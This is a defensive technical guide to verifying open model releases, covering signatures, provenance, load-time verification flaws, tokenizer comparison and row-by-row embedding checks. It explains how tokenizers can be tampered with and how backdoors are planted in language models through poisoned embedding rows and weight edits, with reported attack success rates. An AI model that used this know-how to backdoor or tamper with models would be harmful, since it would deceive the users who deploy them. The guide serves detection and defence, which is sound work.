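Maruseac and colleagues say that one signature can cover a model's tokenizer, weights, configuration files and datasets. They don't mention chat templates, but the signer runs the signing program on a folder, and the manifest includes any template in that folder. A GGUF file contains the weights, tokenizer and template, so one hash covers all three.

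Which files are checked depends on the options that the signer and verifier choose. The software skips Git's own files by default, according to the README of *model transparency*, the project that maintains it. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, publishes a verification command that ignores only .git and .gitattributes. A command that also ignored tokenizer.json would report success even if that file had been tampered with.

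Sigstore's *Releases* describes a riskier option, --ignore_unsigned_files, which accepts files that are in the folder but missing from the manifest. This is convenient when a deployment adds notes or logs. But Transformers reads some optional files if it finds them, such as the older special-token files, so an attacker could add one without changing any signed file. Strict verification would reject the extra file.

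Verification can also fail when no one has tampered with the files. Git repositories often keep large files elsewhere and store a short pointer in their place. IBM tells users to fetch the real files first, because otherwise the program would hash the pointers and report a mismatch.

#### How an identity is bound to a key

A signature proves that someone used a particular private key, but the defender still has to know whose key it was. The specification allows several ways to identify the signer, including certificates that a company issues to itself and plain key pairs. *model-signing 1.1.1*, a release of the software, includes instructions for creating a key pair. With a plain key pair, the verifier needs the publisher's public key from a trusted source, and a thief who copies the private key can sign as the publisher until users stop accepting that key.

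Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. The process runs as follows:

1. The signer logs in with an identity provider such as Google, and the signing program receives a short-lived token. An automated build can get a token from the service that runs it.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the key to the signer's email address or build workflow.
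3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. It records the signature in a public log to which Sigstore can add entries but from which it should never remove any. The entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

The verifier must supply the expected identity and the provider that vouched for it. For IBM's models, the identity is an address at ibm.com. Anyone with an email account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so the counterfeiter of Privacy Filter could have signed the fake repository and printed a matching verification command in its README. The verifier therefore has to get the expected identity, like the hash, from a source other than the repository.

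Publishers can discover misuse by watching the public log for their own identity, as *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises. An entry they did not make would mean that someone had obtained a certificate in their name, perhaps by taking over their account.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Google (2025) states that its case for signing depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. If an attacker edits tokenizer.json before the publisher signs the folder, the signature covers the edited file and every user's check succeeds.

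A build-provenance record, a signed statement of how a file was produced, helps show whether the file is the publisher's own. In the common SLSA format, it lists the source repository, the commit and the automated workflow that ran the build. An investigator can use it to distinguish a release that came through the usual workflow from one that somebody uploaded by hand.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow and had valid provenance. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no provenance. A rule that required provenance would have stopped only the later batch.

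| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash from a trusted source | The received file is identical to the one that someone hashed | Who made the file, and whether it was right at the time |
| Signed manifest | The holder of a known key or identity signed exactly these files | Whether the files were already tampered with, and whether a thief used the identity |
| Build-provenance record | Which source, commit and workflow produced the files | Whether the source and the workflow were clean |

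An old release that the publisher once signed also continues to verify. A defender who wants a particular version still has to pin it.

### How far the hubs have adopted signing

OpenSSF reports that its specification has been built into two hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, though it describes the Kaggle work as an experiment and a prototype. Holmes considers the tools ready for production and argues that the obstacle is adoption.

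Signing with this format is optional for publishers on Hugging Face. IBM does it, but no count of the others appears to exist. The nearest available figure is the 0.21% from 2023, which covers signed commits. A signed commit authenticates a change to a Git repository, whereas the newer format authenticates a set of files wherever they are copied. The figure shows that publishers made little use of an optional feature in 2023, but it is too old to show much about 2026.

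According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the designers built the library so that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face could verify a model's signature at upload, or add one if the model arrived unsigned. A signature added by the hub would be weaker evidence than the publisher's. Nesbitt explains that a package registry's signature shows that a file matches what somebody uploaded. This protects against a tampered mirror, but a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

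Package registries offer some evidence that defaults matter. When npm, the main JavaScript registry, introduced provenance records in 2023, developers had to switch them on. Since July 2025, npm has generated them automatically for supported builds that publish with short-lived credentials. Model publishers who have to install a separate program and run it for each release have more reason to skip the step.

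### Storing the golden reference

Once the files have passed these checks, the defender should store a complete copy. Hashes can show that a later copy differs, but the defender needs the original text to find which vocabulary entry changed. The publisher may also delete the repository or rewrite its history.

The record stored with the copy should contain the repository's full name, the commit ID, the SHA-256 hash of every file, the source of each trusted hash, the identity that signed the manifest and the date of the check. It should also state what the defender could not establish, such as whether a second source confirms the hashes recorded at download. Without that confirmation, the hashes are a much weaker basis for trust than a verified signature, and six months later people are unlikely to remember which one the defender had.

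The machines that run the model should be able to read this copy but not write to it. Otherwise an attacker who edits a deployed tokenizer could edit the copy to match. Legitimate changes should also be recorded. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely keep track of how they alter models after download, so they cannot confirm what they are running.

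### Verifying again when the model loads

Software can check one version of a file and then load another, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) describes several such flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. A model repository can include its own Python code, and Diffusers should refuse to run that code unless the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. The library made this check while downloading the model, then determined which code to load in a later step. An attacker could get past the check by making the later step find code that the check had missed.

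One flaw was a race condition in how Diffusers downloaded a repository. It requested and checked the configuration file first, then requested the rest of the repository. If the user had not pinned a revision, each request fetched the latest version, so an uploader who changed the configuration between the two requests could run code on the user's machine. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, which is too short to target a particular user. But the owner of a popular repository could occasionally make the change and immediately undo it, attacking some of the people downloading it and leaving the repository clean for anyone who inspected it afterwards.

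Another flaw did not depend on timing. When the user named no custom code, the loading step turned Python's empty value, None, into the file name None.py and ran any file with that name. The check used different logic and ignored the file, so an attacker only had to add one file and could leave the configuration unchanged. Strict verification against a publisher's signed manifest would reject a file added by an outsider, but would not help if the publisher were the attacker.

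These flaws let attackers run code, but Zaban and Shani do not report anyone using them to alter a tokenizer. A defender's own script can easily create the same gap. If the script downloads tokenizer.json, confirms the hash, and then loads the model by name with Transformers, the library may fetch a newer revision, and the model would then run with a tokenizer the script never checked. Passing the same commit ID to both steps closes most of this gap. Loading the model from the folder that the script verified, with downloads switched off, is safer.

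In older versions of Diffusers, the check on custom code was part of the download function, so loading a model from a local folder bypassed it. Hugging Face fixed the reported flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April, about three months before Zaban and Shani published the details. The maintainers recommended that users who could not update search their local copies for unexpected Python files (The Hacker News, 2026).

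Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. It affects users who have already allowed a repository's code to run. The library records the commit when it reads the configuration, but in some cases it doesn't use that commit when it fetches the code, so it may fetch a newer version. It prints a warning and runs the code anyway. Transformers has separate settings for the model's revision and the code's, and a careful user pins both.

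Files on disk can change too. OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes Diffusers validating files and then loading them from a cached folder that can change in the meantime. For a tokenizer in a shared cache, the gap between validation and loading may last for weeks. The remedy is to make the folder read-only, then verify it each time the program starts, immediately before loading.

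Some of this checking can be automated. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates a model's signature in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. According to Holmes, the tool stops a model from starting if it fails the check. Google recommends verifying a model when its publisher uploads it to a hub, when someone selects it for deployment, and when a developer uses it as the starting point for further training.

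### Converted, quantised and fine-tuned copies

All these checks compare exact bytes, so they fail after quantisation or fine-tuning, which change the weights. They also fail after conversion to GGUF, even if every number stays the same, because conversion writes everything into a new file with a different layout. The publisher's signature remains valid for the original files but does not cover the new ones.

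A fine-tuned model may still contain some of the original files. If the fine-tuner copied tokenizer.json without changing it, its hash will match the one in the publisher's signed manifest, and the defender can accept that file even though nobody has signed the new weights. Often the hashes differ only because the fine-tuner loaded and saved the tokenizer with another version of the library, which can rearrange the file without changing what it does. The defender then has to compare the contents entry by entry, as with a GGUF.

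A signed statement of derivation could link a converted file back to the publisher's release. Suppose a volunteer quantises the toy model. The statement would give the hash of the publisher's manifest as the input, the conversion program with its version and settings, and the hash of the new GGUF as the output. A defender would check the publisher's signature on the input, the volunteer's signature on the statement, and the hash of the received file. These checks would show who claims to have made this file from that model, which is more than a GGUF's own metadata can show.

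The claim could still be false, because the volunteer might edit the vocabulary during the conversion and omit the edit from the signed statement. A hosted build service could instead sign a record of what it ran, which would be harder to fake. Better still, if the conversion always gives the same output for the same input and settings, anyone could repeat it and compare the hashes, so the defender would no longer need to trust the volunteer.

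Linux distributions have long worked in a similar way. Nesbitt describes how Debian builds programs on its own machines from source code that vetted contributors upload, then signs the results. A model hub could likewise quantise the publisher's signed weights itself and sign the resulting files.

Formats for such statements exist, but model developers have not settled how to connect the statements. In a GitHub discussion, the developer ralphbean points out that model signatures, build provenance and inventories of components, including the foundation model, can all be written as in-toto statements. The discussion does not resolve how the other records should relate to the model's signature or whether the signature should cover their hashes.

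Where no signed derivation exists, software can estimate a model's ancestry from its contents. Help Net Security describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which compares the architecture, tokenizer structure and weights of two models to determine whether they share an origin. One of its signals is the geometry of the embedding table, which is specific to a training run and survives fine-tuning. The toolkit can help a defender identify the base model behind an undocumented upload, and so which publisher's files to compare it with. It can't rule out tampering, because a genuine model with two swapped vocabulary entries still has the ancestry its uploader claims.

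## Comparing a tokenizer with a trusted copy

If a received tokenizer.json and the trusted copy have different hashes, the defender knows only that their bytes differ. Comparing the contents of the two files shows which entry or rule changed, and then running both tokenizers on the same inputs shows what the change does. Running them is also the only way to check a rule that one of the files does not contain in readable form.

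### Putting both files into one layout

Two JSON files can hold the same tokenizer and still differ on almost every line. The order of entries in a JSON object has no meaning, so one program may sort the vocabulary by ID and another alphabetically. Programs may also write é either as the letter itself or as the escape sequence \u00e9.

Library updates also change the layout. According to a comment in llama.cpp's conversion code, one such change came in Transformers 4.45. Older versions wrote each merge rule as one string, such as "n o", with a space between the two pieces. Newer versions write the pieces as a pair, "n" and "o", so that a piece can contain a space. In the old layout, "a b c" could mean "a b" joined to "c" or "a" joined to "b c". Saving an old tokenizer with a newer version therefore changes every line of the merge list but none of the rules.

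The remedy is to convert both files to a canonical form, meaning one fixed layout, before comparing them:

1. Search the raw text for repeated keys. Most JSON readers keep only the last of two entries with the same string, so a repeat disappears once a program has parsed the file.
2. Parse both files and list the vocabulary by ID, one entry per line.
3. Write each merge rule as a pair, and keep the rules in their original order, because the order determines which rule applies first.
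4. List the added tokens by ID, with all their settings.
5. Sort the names of the remaining settings alphabetically, but leave lists in order, since a normaliser applies its steps in sequence.
6. Write every character outside plain ASCII as its numeric code. This exposes invisible characters and distinguishes a Cyrillic "а" from a Latin "a". Unicode normalisation would be a mistake here, because it can turn two different strings into the same one.

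If the canonical forms match, the files differ only in layout. If someone swaps "not" and "now" in the toy tokenizer and saves it with a newer library, the raw comparison shows changes throughout the file, while the canonical comparison shows two changed lines, for IDs 8 and 9.

An older tokenizer file may omit a setting that newer software writes out with its default value. The defender can treat the two files as equal on that setting after confirming that the library version that will load the tokenizer uses the same default.

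### What to compare in each component

| Component | What to compare | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | Every rule, in order | Replace the user's words before anything else happens |
| Pre-splitting rule (the pre-tokenizer) | The whole pattern, character by character | Move the boundaries that tokens cannot cross |
| Vocabulary | The string at every ID; in Unigram, also its score | Change what the model reads and what the user sees |
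| Merge rules | Every pair and its position, plus the settings beside them | Split the same text into different pieces |
| Added and special tokens | String, ID and settings, in every file that lists them | Confuse markers with ordinary text |
| Post-processor | Which special tokens it adds, where, and with which IDs | Add or omit a marker around the input |
| Decoder | Every rule, in order | Alter the model's output after the vocabulary lookup |

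The settings beside the merge rules are easy to overlook. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* describes ignore_merges, which makes the tokenizer look for a whole chunk of text in the vocabulary before applying any merge rules. The source code in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a published version of Hugging Face's tokenizer library, includes a test in which the string ".:.:" becomes one token with ignore_merges on and two with it off, using the same vocabulary and rules.

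Another setting, dropout, skips merge rules at random, and model developers use it in training to vary how a text splits. In another of the library's tests, the word "unrelated" is one token with dropout at 0 and nine tokens with dropout at 1. An attacker could therefore fragment text by changing this one number, without changing the merge list. At values in between, the same text can split differently each time, so a defender who gets inconsistent results from one tokenizer should check this setting first.

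A large difference in the pre-splitting rule may mean the defender has the wrong reference. *TokDrift* (2025), a study of how tokenizers treat computer code, reports consistent differences between model families. Many tokenizers keep runs of one to three digits together, while Qwen and some DeepSeek models separate every digit. Llama 3 detaches English endings such as the "'s" in "it's", and CodeQwen-1.5 has no pre-splitting. If a supposed Llama fine-tune splits numbers the way Qwen does, the defender should check which base model it came from before looking for an edited pattern.

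### Comparing a GGUF with the original

A GGUF file stores its tokens in ID order. To compare them with the publisher's tokenizer.json, the defender makes an empty list with one slot per ID, fills it from the vocabulary and added tokens in tokenizer.json, and checks the two lists slot by slot.

The GGUF's list may be longer, because some models have embedding rows that no string uses and the converter fills those positions with placeholders. Debian's copy of the GGUF specification defines type codes for tokens, including 1 for normal, 3 for control, 5 for unused and 6 for a single byte. Unused rows can explain a block of type 5 placeholders at the end of the list, but not an ordinary word with type 3. The specification also has separate fields for the IDs of the start, end, unknown, separator and padding tokens, which should all match the original.

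The pre-splitting rule is harder to compare. The defender can read the pattern itself in tokenizer.json, but a GGUF file contains only a name for it, in the field tokenizer.ggml.pre. llama.cpp has its own code for each name, and comparing files can't show whether that code behaves like the original pattern. According to the GGUF specification, tokenization from the vocabulary inside a GGUF file may also be less accurate than the original, so even an untampered file can give different token IDs.

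A control conversion helps separate these effects. The defender converts the golden reference with the same version of the converter and compares the resulting GGUF with the received one. Any quirk of the converter appears in both files. Since the format allows a GGUF with only a vocabulary and metadata, the defender may not need to convert the weights.

### Running both tokenizers on the same inputs

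A differential test gives the same inputs to both tokenizers and compares the results. The simplest version decodes every ID one at a time, which usually takes seconds. It finds every swapped pair and every rewritten string, no matter how rare the token is.

The defender should compare the stored strings as well as the decoded text. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses several bytes for most characters outside English, and some tokens contain only part of a character. Such a fragment decodes to a replacement character, so two different fragments can look identical. A swap between them would appear only in the stored strings.

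Decoding does not use the merge rules, the normaliser or the pre-splitting rule, so the defender tests these by encoding every string in the golden reference's vocabulary with both tokenizers. If an attacker has removed the toy rule no + w, the string "now" gives IDs 7 and 5 instead of 9. The defender should compare the two results with each other rather than with the string's original ID, because some genuine strings never encode to their own ID. Those strings give the same result in both copies, so they cause no false alarm.

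Vocabulary strings are too short to exercise rules that depend on context, such as a normaliser rule that replaces a whole phrase. To test these rules, the defender encodes a varied corpus. The defender should keep each document whole, because cutting a text can change its tokens. Zhang and Cao (2026) show in *TokTier* that the Llama 3.1 8B tokenizer has one token for "pipeline" with a space in front, but produces two tokens when it receives "pipe" and "line" separately.

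A useful test corpus includes prose in several languages and scripts, program code, numbers and emoji. A thread on the Hugging Face forum, *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!*, suggests short probes such as a leading space, a line break, several spaces in a row, accented letters and chat markers. Encoding everything with automatic special tokens both on and off also tests the post-processor. Decoding the token sequences tests decoder rules that act across several tokens.

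Ordinary text may still miss rare cases in the pre-splitting rule, so it helps to construct inputs that trigger them. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) describes a set of 57,728 short strings. Each string places a change from one character class to another between one of 16 left-hand contexts and one of 11 right-hand contexts, and the test records whether the reference tokenizer starts a new piece at the change. A defender could use such a set to compare the received tokenizer with the golden reference.

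Two untampered programs can agree almost perfectly, so a mismatch is worth investigating. *Delta Tokenizer* reports a fast encoder that gave the same IDs as Hugging Face's library on 3.8 billion web documents, for all eleven tokenizers tested. Zhang and Cao compared another fast program, Gigatoken, with the same library and found 558 mismatches in 41.8 billion comparisons, each of one document under one tokenizer. At that rate, a test of one million documents would have about a 1.3% chance of finding a mismatch. Every mismatch Zhang and Cao kept arose because the two programs used different versions of the Unicode character data.

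### Why a round trip hides exchanged IDs

Without a trusted copy, the obvious test is to encode a text, decode the result and check whether the output matches the original. This can't detect any attack that only exchanges token IDs, because decoding uses the same altered mapping and reverses the exchange.

Let E be the genuine encoder and D the genuine decoder. The attacker chooses a permutation π of the token IDs and gives the string that had ID i the new ID π(i). The inverse, π⁻¹, maps each new ID back to the original.

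The normaliser and the pre-splitting rule work on text, so the exchange doesn't affect them. The merge rules in tokenizer.json name their pieces as strings, and the source code on Docs.rs shows that the library looks up the IDs of those strings as it loads the file. The text therefore breaks into the same pieces as before, with different numbers attached. For any text x, the tampered encoder gives

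E′(x) = π(E(x)),

where π acts on each ID in turn. In the tampered vocabulary, each ID belongs to the string that used to have the ID π⁻¹ gives. For any sequence of IDs y, the tampered decoder therefore gives

D′(y) = D(π⁻¹(y)).

Putting the two together,

D′(E′(x)) = D(π⁻¹(π(E(x)))) = D(E(x)).

Encoding and then decoding any text gives exactly the same result as with the genuine tokenizer, whether π swaps one pair of IDs or shuffles the whole vocabulary. If π moves a special token, this holds only as long as the attacker also updates the other settings that refer to its ID. The round trip does not run the model, so it does not test the effect of giving the model π(E(x)) instead of E(x).

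Starting a round-trip test from an ID instead of a text doesn't reveal swapped tokens either. If "yes" and "no" have exchanged IDs, ID 7 decodes to "yes", and "yes" encodes back to 7.

Decoding every ID and re-encoding the result can expose a rewritten output string that a round trip from text misses. In the earlier example, the attacker changed the toy string at ID 9 from "now" to "not now". If the attacker also deletes the rule no + w, a user's "now" becomes "no" and "w", which decode to "now", so the round trip from text still succeeds. But ID 9 decodes to "not now", which encodes to 8, 6, 7, 5 instead of 9, and this mismatch exposes the edit.

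#### What happens if the merge rule stays

If the attacker forgets to delete the merge rule, the file should not load. For each merge rule, version 0.22.2 of the library looks up both pieces and the joined string in the vocabulary, and it stops with an error if any of the three is missing. In the toy case, the error would read "Token `now` out of vocabulary", according to the source on Docs.rs.

This makes HiddenLayer's demonstration somewhat puzzling. Divyanshu describes each edit as one replaced string and does not mention merge rules. One of the strings was "ls", which a byte-pair tokenizer normally builds by joining "l" and "s", and another was the closing bracket, which is normally a piece in many rules. If those rules were still in place, this version of the library should reject the edited file. Perhaps Divyanshu also removed the rules, or used software without the check.

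Removing the rules leaves more evidence. To rewrite the closing bracket, an attacker would have to delete every rule that uses it and every rule that builds on the results, which would make all those longer tokens unreachable. The tokenizer would also have no entry for a closing bracket that a user types. If the file defines neither an unknown token nor a fallback to single bytes, the library's code skips unknown characters. Closing brackets would then vanish from the input, and even encoding text and decoding it again would reveal the edit.

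An attacker could instead keep the old string and give the new one the same ID, which passes the loading check but leaves a duplicate ID. NVIDIA described the decoding of such an ID as undefined. The library's code for byte-pair tokenizers builds the decoding table by going through a hash map, which has no fixed order, and the last string it reaches replaces the earlier one, so the ID may decode to a different string after the program restarts.

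The loading check applies only to byte-pair tokenizers in this library. Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers have no merge rules, and llama.cpp reads a GGUF's vocabulary with its own code.

### Two swapped entries among 100,000

If an attacker swaps two tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, decoding every ID with both the suspect tokenizer and the trusted copy takes 200,000 lookups and always finds exactly two differences.

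Checking a random sample of IDs is unreliable. A sample of 1,000 misses both altered entries 98% of the time, since each has a 99% chance of being left out. Even a sample of half the vocabulary misses both a quarter of the time.

The success of a corpus test depends on how common the swapped words are. If each makes up a fraction f of all tokens, a corpus of N tokens contains neither with probability of about (1 − 2f)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−2fN). For a corpus of one million tokens:

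| Each swapped word occurs once in | Expected occurrences of the pair | Chance of missing the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 200 | practically zero |
| 1 million tokens | 2 | 14% |
| 10 million tokens | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 million tokens | 0.02 | 98% |

For words that occur once in 10 million tokens, the defender would need about 23 million tokens to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%. Real text requires more, because a rare name tends to appear many times in one document and nowhere else. Names are also plausible targets. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a model misclassify chosen film and actor names. The corpus test therefore can't replace enumeration, and is meant to find changed rules that enumeration can't reach.

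### Differences with innocent causes

Publishers sometimes correct their own tokenizers, so two genuine copies from different dates can behave differently. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) examined the vocabularies of many open models and found that the tokenizers of Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi split up HTML tags that had their own special tokens, so no text could produce those tokens. The Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem, while 01.AI advised users to avoid the fast version of its tokenizer.

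Padding makes a vocabulary look larger than it is. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo list 50,400 tokens for GPT-J and 50,257 for GPT-2. Developers often round the size up because some table sizes run faster on their hardware. The forum thread above advises users who have added tokens to check that the tokenizer, the configuration and the embedding table all have the same size, but in a padded model these sizes can differ even when nothing is wrong.

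Many publishers also include reserved tokens, which let fine-tuners add markers without enlarging the vocabulary, so a renamed reserved token is easy to dismiss as harmless. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* warns that an attacker could take over a reserved token in the same way, without changing the vocabulary size or adding files. The paper's experiments appended tokens instead, so they did not test this proposed attack. The defender should ask what the renamed token is for and then examine its embedding row.

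Conversion software can be out of date. The forum thread began when a user fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and llama.cpp's converter failed to produce a GGUF. The converter computes a fingerprint of how a tokenizer behaves and looks it up in a list, but this tokenizer's fingerprint wasn't there. Other users suspected that fine-tuning had altered the tokenizer files. They advised converting the original base model with the same software, then comparing file hashes and token IDs. They also warned against adding the fingerprint by hand, because a wrong match would produce a GGUF that splits text incorrectly. The user added it anyway, treating the tokenizer as a Qwen2 one, and later wrote that the maintainers had fixed the problem in llama.cpp, so the converter's list seems to have been incomplete.

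Sometimes the tokenizer is missing. *KinyaMed* (2026), a study of clinical text models, describes a case in which the loading software supplied a five-token vocabulary without raising an error. The model could no longer read its input but still returned well-formed probabilities. The researchers first thought the model itself had failed, and found the real cause only because the results contradicted an earlier measurement. They recommend checking the vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens in a fixed sentence each time the system starts.

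### Deciding whether a difference is tampering

The most useful way to test a proposed cause is to check that it reproduces the exact difference. If the fine-tuner says that a library update rewrote the file, the defender can load the trusted copy with that version of the library, save it, and compare the result with the received file. If the publisher supposedly corrected the file, the corrected version should be in the publisher's own commit history. Any differences that these causes don't reproduce remain unexplained.

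The pattern of the changes is weaker evidence. Library updates and padding usually affect a whole list or a block at the end, while an attacker may need to change only two entries. But an attacker can hide those two changes in a file that a library update has also rewritten, so the defender should filter out layout changes before judging the pattern.

An ordinary word's ID that now maps to a different string is still the most serious finding. New markers in reserved or added positions are more often legitimate, especially if the model's documentation lists them.

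The defender may not need to know what caused an edit to remove it. If a fine-tuned model is supposed to use its base model's tokenizer unchanged, the defender can replace the received files with the golden reference. The forum thread recommends the same step for accidental changes, but only if the fine-tuner added no tokens, because otherwise the base model's files may no longer match the embedding table. A model that performs much worse with the genuine tokenizer may have been trained with the altered one. The defender should also keep the received files, since an unexplained edit is a reason to distrust the rest of the upload.

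### Checks without a trusted copy

If no trusted copy exists, the defender can still look for vocabulary entries that normal tokenizer training would be unlikely to produce, such as unusually long ones. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives the 99th percentile of token length for nine tokenizers, from 12 for CodeLlama to 21 for Llama 4. Llama 4 has 200,000 tokens, so as many as 2,000 genuine ones may be longer than 21. Sorting the strings by length and reading the longest is therefore more practical than rejecting everything above a limit.

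Some of the longest entries will look strange but be genuine. Land and Bartolo found an entry in StarCoder2 with more than 50 characters of lorem ipsum placeholder text. Short strings can also be dangerous. HiddenLayer's file-deletion command had only seven characters, while its altered web-address string had 31.

The defender can also search for complete web addresses, shell commands with arguments, and fragments of tool calls. Searching for punctuation alone would produce many false alarms, because models learn from program code. For example, Phi-4's genuine vocabulary has a token for the "://" in web addresses, and Land and Bartolo list entries such as "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative" in Qwen models. A host name or a command aimed at a particular file is much harder to explain as a result of training on code.

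A sharper test passes each ordinary string through the tokenizer's own pre-splitting rule. Training builds tokens within the chunks this rule produces, so a token that the rule splits could not have come from training under it. The seven-character command has a space between two words, so most tokenizers would split it. The test also raises false alarms, as in the OLMo tokenizer, where Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, apparently because of a configuration problem. The test does not work for CodeQwen-1.5, which has no pre-splitting rule.

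Duplicate IDs and gaps are quick to count. Gaps near the end may be padding, but a gap among ordinary words needs an explanation. Two IDs that decode to the same text are weaker evidence of tampering than a duplicate ID. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral have a token for every byte as well as tokens for ordinary characters, so two of their IDs can decode to the same letter. Comparing the stored strings rather than the decoded text avoids this false alarm.

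Decoding every ID and re-encoding the result also produces failures without tampering, because partial characters and unreachable tokens don't return to their own IDs. Sequences of IDs fail even more often. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on text generated by Llama 2 7B, where decoding and re-encoding changed fewer than 0.3% of tokens but changed at least one token in 33.6% of 200-token texts. A defender should therefore check which IDs fail, and treat a long or command-like string among them as the warning sign.

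Broken merge rules also have ordinary causes. In *Problem with AutoTokenizer*, a forum user got the "out of vocabulary" error with Transformers' automatic loader, but the same program worked with the tokenizer class made for that model. In *How do I remove tokens from a BPE Tokenizer's vocabulary?*, another user describes having to remove the matching merge rules along with the unwanted tokens, and forgetting to do so would cause the same error as careless tampering.

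A stricter check looks for rules that join a piece no earlier rule has built, which can reveal deleted or reordered rules. Researchers call a merge list without such rules "proper". According to *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, the genuine lists of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 are improper, so this check would flag even untampered copies of these widely used models.

A clean swap passes all these checks, so the defender has to test the model itself, for example by asking it to spell or define words.

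## Checking an embedding table row by row

Even if every entry in a tokenizer matches the trusted copy, the model can still process a token incorrectly, because the tokenizer files don't contain the embedding vectors. An attacker who changes a token's row in the embedding table changes the model's input wherever that token appears. The text, the token IDs and all the other weights can stay unchanged.

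### How one row becomes a trigger

The attacker usually picks a token that ordinary users almost never type. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used five short strings, including "cf" and "mn". They wanted BERT to label any film review containing one of these strings as positive, even after the victim had fine-tuned the model on clean data.

Kurita and colleagues began with a step they called embedding surgery. They used a simple classifier to pick the ten words most strongly associated with positive reviews, favoring common words. They then averaged the embedding rows of those words from a model fine-tuned on clean data and replaced the row for the trigger "cf" with the average, so the model processed "cf" as a blend of the ten positive words.

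The full attack also trained the whole model on poisoned examples. After the victim's fine-tuning, it succeeded on 100% of triggered sentences, while accuracy on clean ones was 92.3%, against 92.9% for an untampered model. The results for surgery alone come from a harsher test, in which the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. In that test, surgery alone had a real but undependable effect, flipping 38.6% of negative sentences, compared with 6.3% for a clean model and 63.1% for the full attack.

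Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that changing one row could be enough to plant a backdoor. They froze every other weight in BERT, inserted the trigger word at random places in sentences, and used gradient descent to adjust its row until the model gave the label they wanted. After each step they rescaled the row to its original length, so that a check of row lengths would not detect the change. The attack changes only 768 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters.

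| Review dataset | Attack success, using the task's own data | Attack success, using only general text | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 100% | 100% | 92.55%, 92.55% |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 99.24% | 98.61% | 93.58%, 93.57% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 100% | 99.94% | 97.03%, 97.00% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes because a sentence without the trigger never uses the edited row. The general text came from Wikipedia, so the attacker needed no data from the victim's task. The attack was weaker when Yang and colleagues prepared the row on short sentences and used it on longer reviews, and in one case its success rate fell to 73%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean film reviews for three rounds, and the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. They also gave one model five triggers, each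 tied to a different label, and nearly all of the triggered inputs got the intended label.

### Newer models

These experiments used text classifiers with a handful of labels, and a chat model's output is harder to control. The closest result for a larger model comes from an attack called TrojFM, which changed only the trigger tokens' rows in Llama-3-8B and succeeded 93.5 to 98.3% of the time, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another attack, EmbedX, which first finds a vector that produces the attacker's behaviour and then moves the rows of real tokens towards it. Several ordinary-looking tokens can then trigger the same behaviour, so a defender who finds one moved row should look for others that moved in the same direction.

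Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and there appears to be no published test of a single-row edit on a 2026 chat model. More recently, Tanveer (2026) tested a small edit elsewhere in the weights. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, he made Microsoft's Phi-2 produce a fixed marker by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters, or roughly 5,600. The edited model's most likely next token matched the original's on all eight test prompts. The procedure picks whichever weight row gives it the most leverage, so a defender who checks only the embedding table could miss the edit. The comparison described below works on the rows of any matrix.

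Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Embedding Poisoning* that altering the vectors a model's embedding layer produces can defeat its safety training. They made the change with code packaged alongside the model, which left the stored rows intact, so comparing the rows would not detect the attack.

### Comparing each row with a trusted copy

Comparing rows is useful when the hash of the weights differs for a legitimate reason, such as quantisation or fine-tuning, or when the defender wants to know which token's embedding someone edited.

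1. Load both embedding tables and convert them to the same number format. A quantised table has to be expanded to ordinary decimals first.
2. Match the rows by token string, since a fine-tuner may have added tokens or moved them to other IDs.
3. For each pair of rows, subtract one from the other and compute the length of the result, called the difference norm. Divide it by the length of the trusted row to get a relative difference.
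4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two rows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
5. Sort the tokens by each measure in turn, and read the strings of those that changed most.
6. If the model has a separate output head, repeat the process there, since an edit to one of its rows changes how readily the model picks that token.

Here is the result for four rows of the toy table, with invented changes:

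| Token | Trusted row | Received row | Difference norm | Relative difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.9, 0.4 | −0.9, 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| no | −0.8, 0.3 | −0.79, 0.31 | 0.014 | 1.7% | 0.9999 |
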